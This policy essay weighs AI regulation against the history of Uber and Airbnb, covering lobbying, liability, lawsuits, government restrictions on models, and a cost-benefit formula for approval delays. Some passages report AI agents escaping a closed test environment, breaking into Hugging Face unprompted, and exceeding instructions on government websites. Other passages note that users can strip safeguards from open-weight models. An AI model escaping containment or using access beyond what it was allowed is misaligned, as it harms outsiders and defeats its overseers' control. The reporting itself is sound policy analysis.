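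Teachout would rather strengthen ordinary liability, which lets people sue a company that harms them through carelessness or a defective product. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout cites Section 230, a federal law that shields internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, as a warning. In Teachout's view, it led a generation of technology investors to expect their own set of rules.

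If this is right, the AI companies are still regulatory entrepreneurs in Barry and Pollman's sense, because their plans depend on changing the law. They would also be more like Uber than they first appear, because Uber asked for regulation too. The state ride-hailing laws it helped draft set requirements for insurance and background checks, and removed cities' power to require more.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal fits Teachout's description well because it offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state law. Recent proposals by Anthropic's Dario Amodei fit it less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so that obeying an AI law would not protect a company from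 lawsuits.

The antitrust part of Teachout's case does apply to Anthropic. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. But even a sincere company would worry about antitrust law, because an agreement to slow down is an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce. However, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

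### Which laws the companies supported

The companies' positions on actual legislation are better evidence of their motives than their essays are, and OpenAI and Anthropic have often disagreed:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for amendments, then wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs |
| Federal preemption without federal safety rules (2025) | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed it publicly |
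| SB 53, California (2025) | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead | Endorsed it |
| Audit law, Illinois (2026) | Endorsed it | Supported a competing bill |

OpenAI asked for regulation in general but resisted the binding bills of 2024 and 2025. Its endorsement of audits in Illinois suggests that its position has changed, or at least that it expected some state regulation anyway. Brockman's personal donations to Leading the Future also conflict with the November post, since the group campaigned against the sponsor of New York's safety law.

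Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently, both on legislation and in its election spending. This makes it more plausible that its support is sincere, although the company also gains commercially from its reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly.

Other large technology companies have continued to oppose state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google, was still pressing for a single federal rulebook at the end of November. A day later, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. A company can easily support a global agreement that is far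 off while its trade group opposes stricter rules that would take effect sooner.

### What restraint has cost

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. The pause ran from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

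Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but costly measures would more likely have pushed them down.

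The effect on safety is also small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they already have, so most of the progress continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

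The waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. Because both sets of estimates come from one model, they do not confirm each other.

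Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, even under the law he proposes, the waiting period would provide only a few months, though the government's power to block models could add more. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

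None of this proves that Anthropic is insincere, since a company that believes it cannot slow down alone would be expected to take only small steps while asking for a law. But steps that sacrifice little are weak evidence of sincerity. More persuasive evidence would be a company spending heavily to help pass a law that made it lose its lead, or keeping to a long delay after its rivals had moved ahead.

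### Two lawsuits from opposite directions

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives some support to Amodei's caution, because it shows that a company can face expensive litigation just for agreeing with a rival in public.

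On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued the same companies and Meta in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

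The subscribers treat talk of a slowdown as evidence of collusion, and the nonprofits treat the same leaders' warnings as evidence that the companies should stop. The warnings give critics arguments against the AI companies, which Uber avoided by insisting that its service was safe. This is some evidence that the warnings are not only a strategy, since a company that wanted only favorable rules could ask for them without describing its product as a threat to humanity.

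The nonprofits' suit also tests Teachout's claim that existing law can deal with catastrophic risk. Teachout expected liability to work partly through investors, who would refuse to fund a company that disclosed such dangers. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public despite Amodei's warnings, so investors have not been much of a restraint. A court order would be a stronger restraint, and the companies' popularity or usefulness would not protect them from it as it might in a legislature. But the order would bind only the defendants, so developers elsewhere could continue.

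## Can mistakes be corrected afterwards? Permissionless innovation and precaution

The case for permissionless innovation depends on governments being able to fix a new technology's problems after they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, did much to popularize the idea with *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He made an exception where someone can show convincingly that an invention would seriously harm society.

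Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer applied this view to Uber and Airbnb in *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* (2014). They argued that many of the old rules had ended up protecting incumbents from competition. They also argued that the original reason for the rules had weakened, because an app can show ratings from earlier passengers, whereas someone who hails a cab knows nothing about the driver. They wanted cities to relax the old rules for everyone instead of extending them to the newcomers.

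*Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar case for AI. Levine argues that a rule does the most harm by preventing new products from being developed, and that this harm goes unnoticed because people don't miss, for example, a medicine that never existed. Levine points to Europe, where regulation is stricter and the seven largest technology companies are together worth a twentieth as much as their American counterparts. This is weak evidence, because Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages, and its companies were behind before most of its technology laws existed.

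The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that favors light regulation, adds that a regulator who waits can see how people use a technology and then write a better rule, whereas a bad early rule may be hard to repeal. Its main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passengers' safety until there had been enough flights to learn from, unless a serious incident occurred first. Operators had to explain the risks to passengers in writing and get their consent.

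This precedent gives permissionless innovation only partial support. Operators still needed a license for each launch, and the agency kept its power to protect the general public, who had not agreed to the risk as passengers could. Waiting for evidence can also easily turn into not regulating. Congress originally meant the ban on passenger rules to end in 2012 but has extended it several times, including in 2024, when it moved the end date to 2028.

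### What cities gained and what they corrected

Uber's benefits to riders were large. In 2016 the economists Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn and colleagues, some of whom worked at Uber, estimated the consumer surplus from UberX, the company's basic service. Consumer surplus is the most that customers would have paid minus what they did pay. Uber's software calculated a precise price increase for busy periods but rounded it before showing it to riders, so people in nearly identical conditions saw different prices. By comparing how often these riders booked, the economists could tell how much higher prices reduced demand. They estimated a surplus of $2.9 billion in four American cities in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar riders spent.

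The estimate leaves out traffic, drivers' pay and taxi owners' losses. It also measures how riders react on the spot, when they may have no other way home. Still, no regulator could have calculated it before Uber was operating.

New York later restricted both companies despite their popularity. In August 2018, three years after Uber defeated Bill de Blasio's proposed cap, the city stopped issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars, which by then numbered about 80,000. It also set a minimum pay rate for drivers. Economists advising the city calculated the rate from trip records that ride-hailing companies had to hand over, which supports ICLE's claim that regulators learn from a technology in use.

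New York City took much longer to deal with Airbnb. A 2010 state law already banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, but many hosts ignored it. Local Law 18, which the city began enforcing in September 2023, requires hosts to register and bars platforms from processing payments for unregistered short stays. During a short stay, the host must be present and can take at most two guests. Airbnb's short-term listings in the city fell by more than 80 percent within months.

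Hungary went further than New York. In 2016 its parliament let the authorities block unlicensed ride-hailing services online, and Uber left that July. Uber returned to Budapest in 2024 through a partnership with a licensed taxi company, so the ban was reversible too.

### What came too late

These corrections did not make up for all the harm done in the meantime. Many New York taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, which then lost most of their value. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019, and several drivers in financial trouble took their own lives in 2018. After a hunger strike in 2021, the largest lender agreed to reduce loans to $170,000 and the city agreed to guarantee them. Uber was only partly responsible. Brian Rosenthal's 2019 investigation for The New York Times put much of the blame on lenders, and on city officials who had promoted medallions as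 a safe investment.

Airbnb's effect on rents is harder to measure, because an improving neighborhood attracts both tourists and higher-paying tenants. To account for this, Barron, Kung and Proserpio compared areas with many and few tourist businesses as public interest in Airbnb grew, in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents* (2021). They found that a 1 percent increase in listings raised rents by 0.018 percent. Listings were growing so quickly that this growth added about $9 to the monthly rent each year in the median zip code, roughly a fifth of the total increase. Removing the listings might bring rents down again, but it would not compensate tenants who had already paid more or moved away.

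### Why AI may be harder to correct

Even so, the governments dealing with these harms had authority over the people and property involved. New York could count the cars on its streets and fine the hosts in its apartments. AI's harms can cross borders, so they may occur in a country whose government had no say over the model that caused them. Barry and Pollman thought a product's local popularity was a poor guide in such cases.

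Open-weight models make correction harder still, because nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models, notes that users can also remove or get around their safeguards. Uber's service in Hungary stopped when the company left, but every existing copy of an open-weight model would keep working even if its developer went bankrupt.

Advocates of precaution also worry about losses that no later rule could reverse. A model might help someone cause a deadly epidemic, or a system might permanently escape human control. Neither has happened, so anyone estimating the probability has to rely on indirect evidence.

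In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment with limited internet access. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the models found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test. Nobody had told them to. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, reports that by late August Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious containment failures of their own. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that one group of agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and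 posted it elsewhere online.

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. They were limited, and the companies noticed them and tightened their controls, as supporters of permissionless innovation would expect. But the Hugging Face breach is a problem for simple versions of both permissionless innovation and precaution. It happened while OpenAI was still testing, and one of the models involved had not been released, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented it.

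Criminals could also use such hacking abilities deliberately, especially with open-weight models whose safeguards they have removed. But ICLE argued in July that open models help defenders too, because they let defensive tools spread widely.

The best experiment on biological risk partly supports the skeptics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, which shows that good answers from a chatbot do not automatically give a beginner practical skill. However, the models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones, and the trial did not test whether they help trained biologists.

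### What happened when Washington intervened

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for models that scored above a threshold. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a law to support it.

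Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to get much the same result. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

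The government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Access returned in less than three weeks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

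The Trump administration then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI complied but objected to making such requests the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

Both cases suggest that a large user base protects a model from a ban less than it protected Uber. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, yet it went offline the day the order arrived. Uber could keep thousands of drivers on the road while it argued with a city, but Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the government had to order only one company to act. The government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way.

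Being able to stop a release does not give the government a working approval system, though. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice, and that the framework's secrecy would let an administration favor its friends. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the rules were still unpublished in mid-October. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing might be necessary but calls this version arbitrary, because it had no agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

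GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that the government had cleared, was among those involved in the Hugging Face breach. A review of how customers might misuse a model can evidently miss risks that arise in the developer's own tests.

### A worked example

An invented example helps to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth B each year, and requiring approval would delay it by d years. There is a probability p that it turns out to be harmful. In that case it does harm h each year for the t years it takes to correct the problem, and also causes a permanent loss, L. Approval prevents a share e of the harm. Going first is better when:

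B × d > e × p × (h × t + L)

The left side is the cost of waiting, and the right side is the harm that waiting can be expected to prevent. In all three cases below, B is 100, d is 3, h is 80 and t is 3. The units could be millions of dollars.

| Invented case | p | L | e | Cost of waiting | Harm prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm, fully correctable | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 300 | 120 | Go first |
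| Unlikely harm, large permanent loss | 0.05 | 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 512 | Wait |
| Same risk, but approval prevents half the harm | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 300 | 256 | Go first |

Uber and Airbnb were close to the first case, although the drivers' deaths and bankruptcies mean that L was not zero. We can therefore learn little from their history about a technology for which L could be very large. In the second case, waiting is better even though harm is ten times less likely, because the permanent loss outweighs everything else.

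The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. If approval prevented all the harm, waiting would be better in the second case whenever p was above about 3 percent. Two people who accept the same formula could therefore disagree about policy because one thinks the chance of disaster is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent. Thierer allows an exception for serious harm, so much of the dispute is about how strong the evidence must be before the exception applies.

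Supporters of going first often reply that rivals abroad would develop the dangerous model anyway, which lowers e in the formula. Trump made a version of this argument in September, saying that America was far ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes". The argument has some force, particularly when foreign developers publish their models' weights. But if a rival is months behind, there is still time to repair vulnerable software. And if customers can use the rival's product instead, they lose less by waiting, which lowers B.

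The value of e also depends on what governments do. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that same month to share information on AI dangers, and a stronger agreement could make approval more effective in both countries. An essay in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that two fallacies lie behind American policy, one of them the claim that America can't regulate because China won't.

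The length of the delay matters as much. If approval took 30 days instead of three years, the loss from waiting would fall from 300 to about 8. A review would then be worthwhile in the second case even if it prevented only 2 percent of the harm. Critics of approval doubt that reviews stay short. ICLE cites General Motors, which asked federal regulators in 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car. The agency took 15 months just to invite public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before getting a decision.

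### Approval only for the most dangerous capabilities

To limit the harm from delays, several proposals would require approval for very few models. One way is to base the threshold on what a model can do. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing but creates the kind of test that a licensing system would need. Most models would fall below the threshold, and developers could release them without waiting. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the decision is disclosed to the public and can be challenged in court.

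The rules could also depend on whether a release is reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Anthropic started this way with Mythos, which it gave to selected organizations before releasing the more restricted Fable to the public. Published model weights can't be withdrawn, so it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence beforehand. Requiring approval before release doesn't help with accidents during testing. For these, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold recommends mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases, and more information about how companies use models internally.

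Charlie Bullock and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, call their approach "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the expertise and legal powers they might need later. Like ICLE, Bullock and Winter want to keep options open, but they think waiting passively can close them, because capable institutions take years to build.

Under another proposal published by LawAI, policymakers would write a rule now but activate it only when AI had made compliance cheap. In its example, a rule on exporting models with risky capabilities would take effect once an automated system could identify them with error rates of at most 1 percent and for no more than $10,000 per model. This would spare small companies an expensive process. But the proposal depends on cheap compliance tools arriving before the worst dangers do, and an official who opposed the rule could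 delay it by not certifying that the tools were ready.
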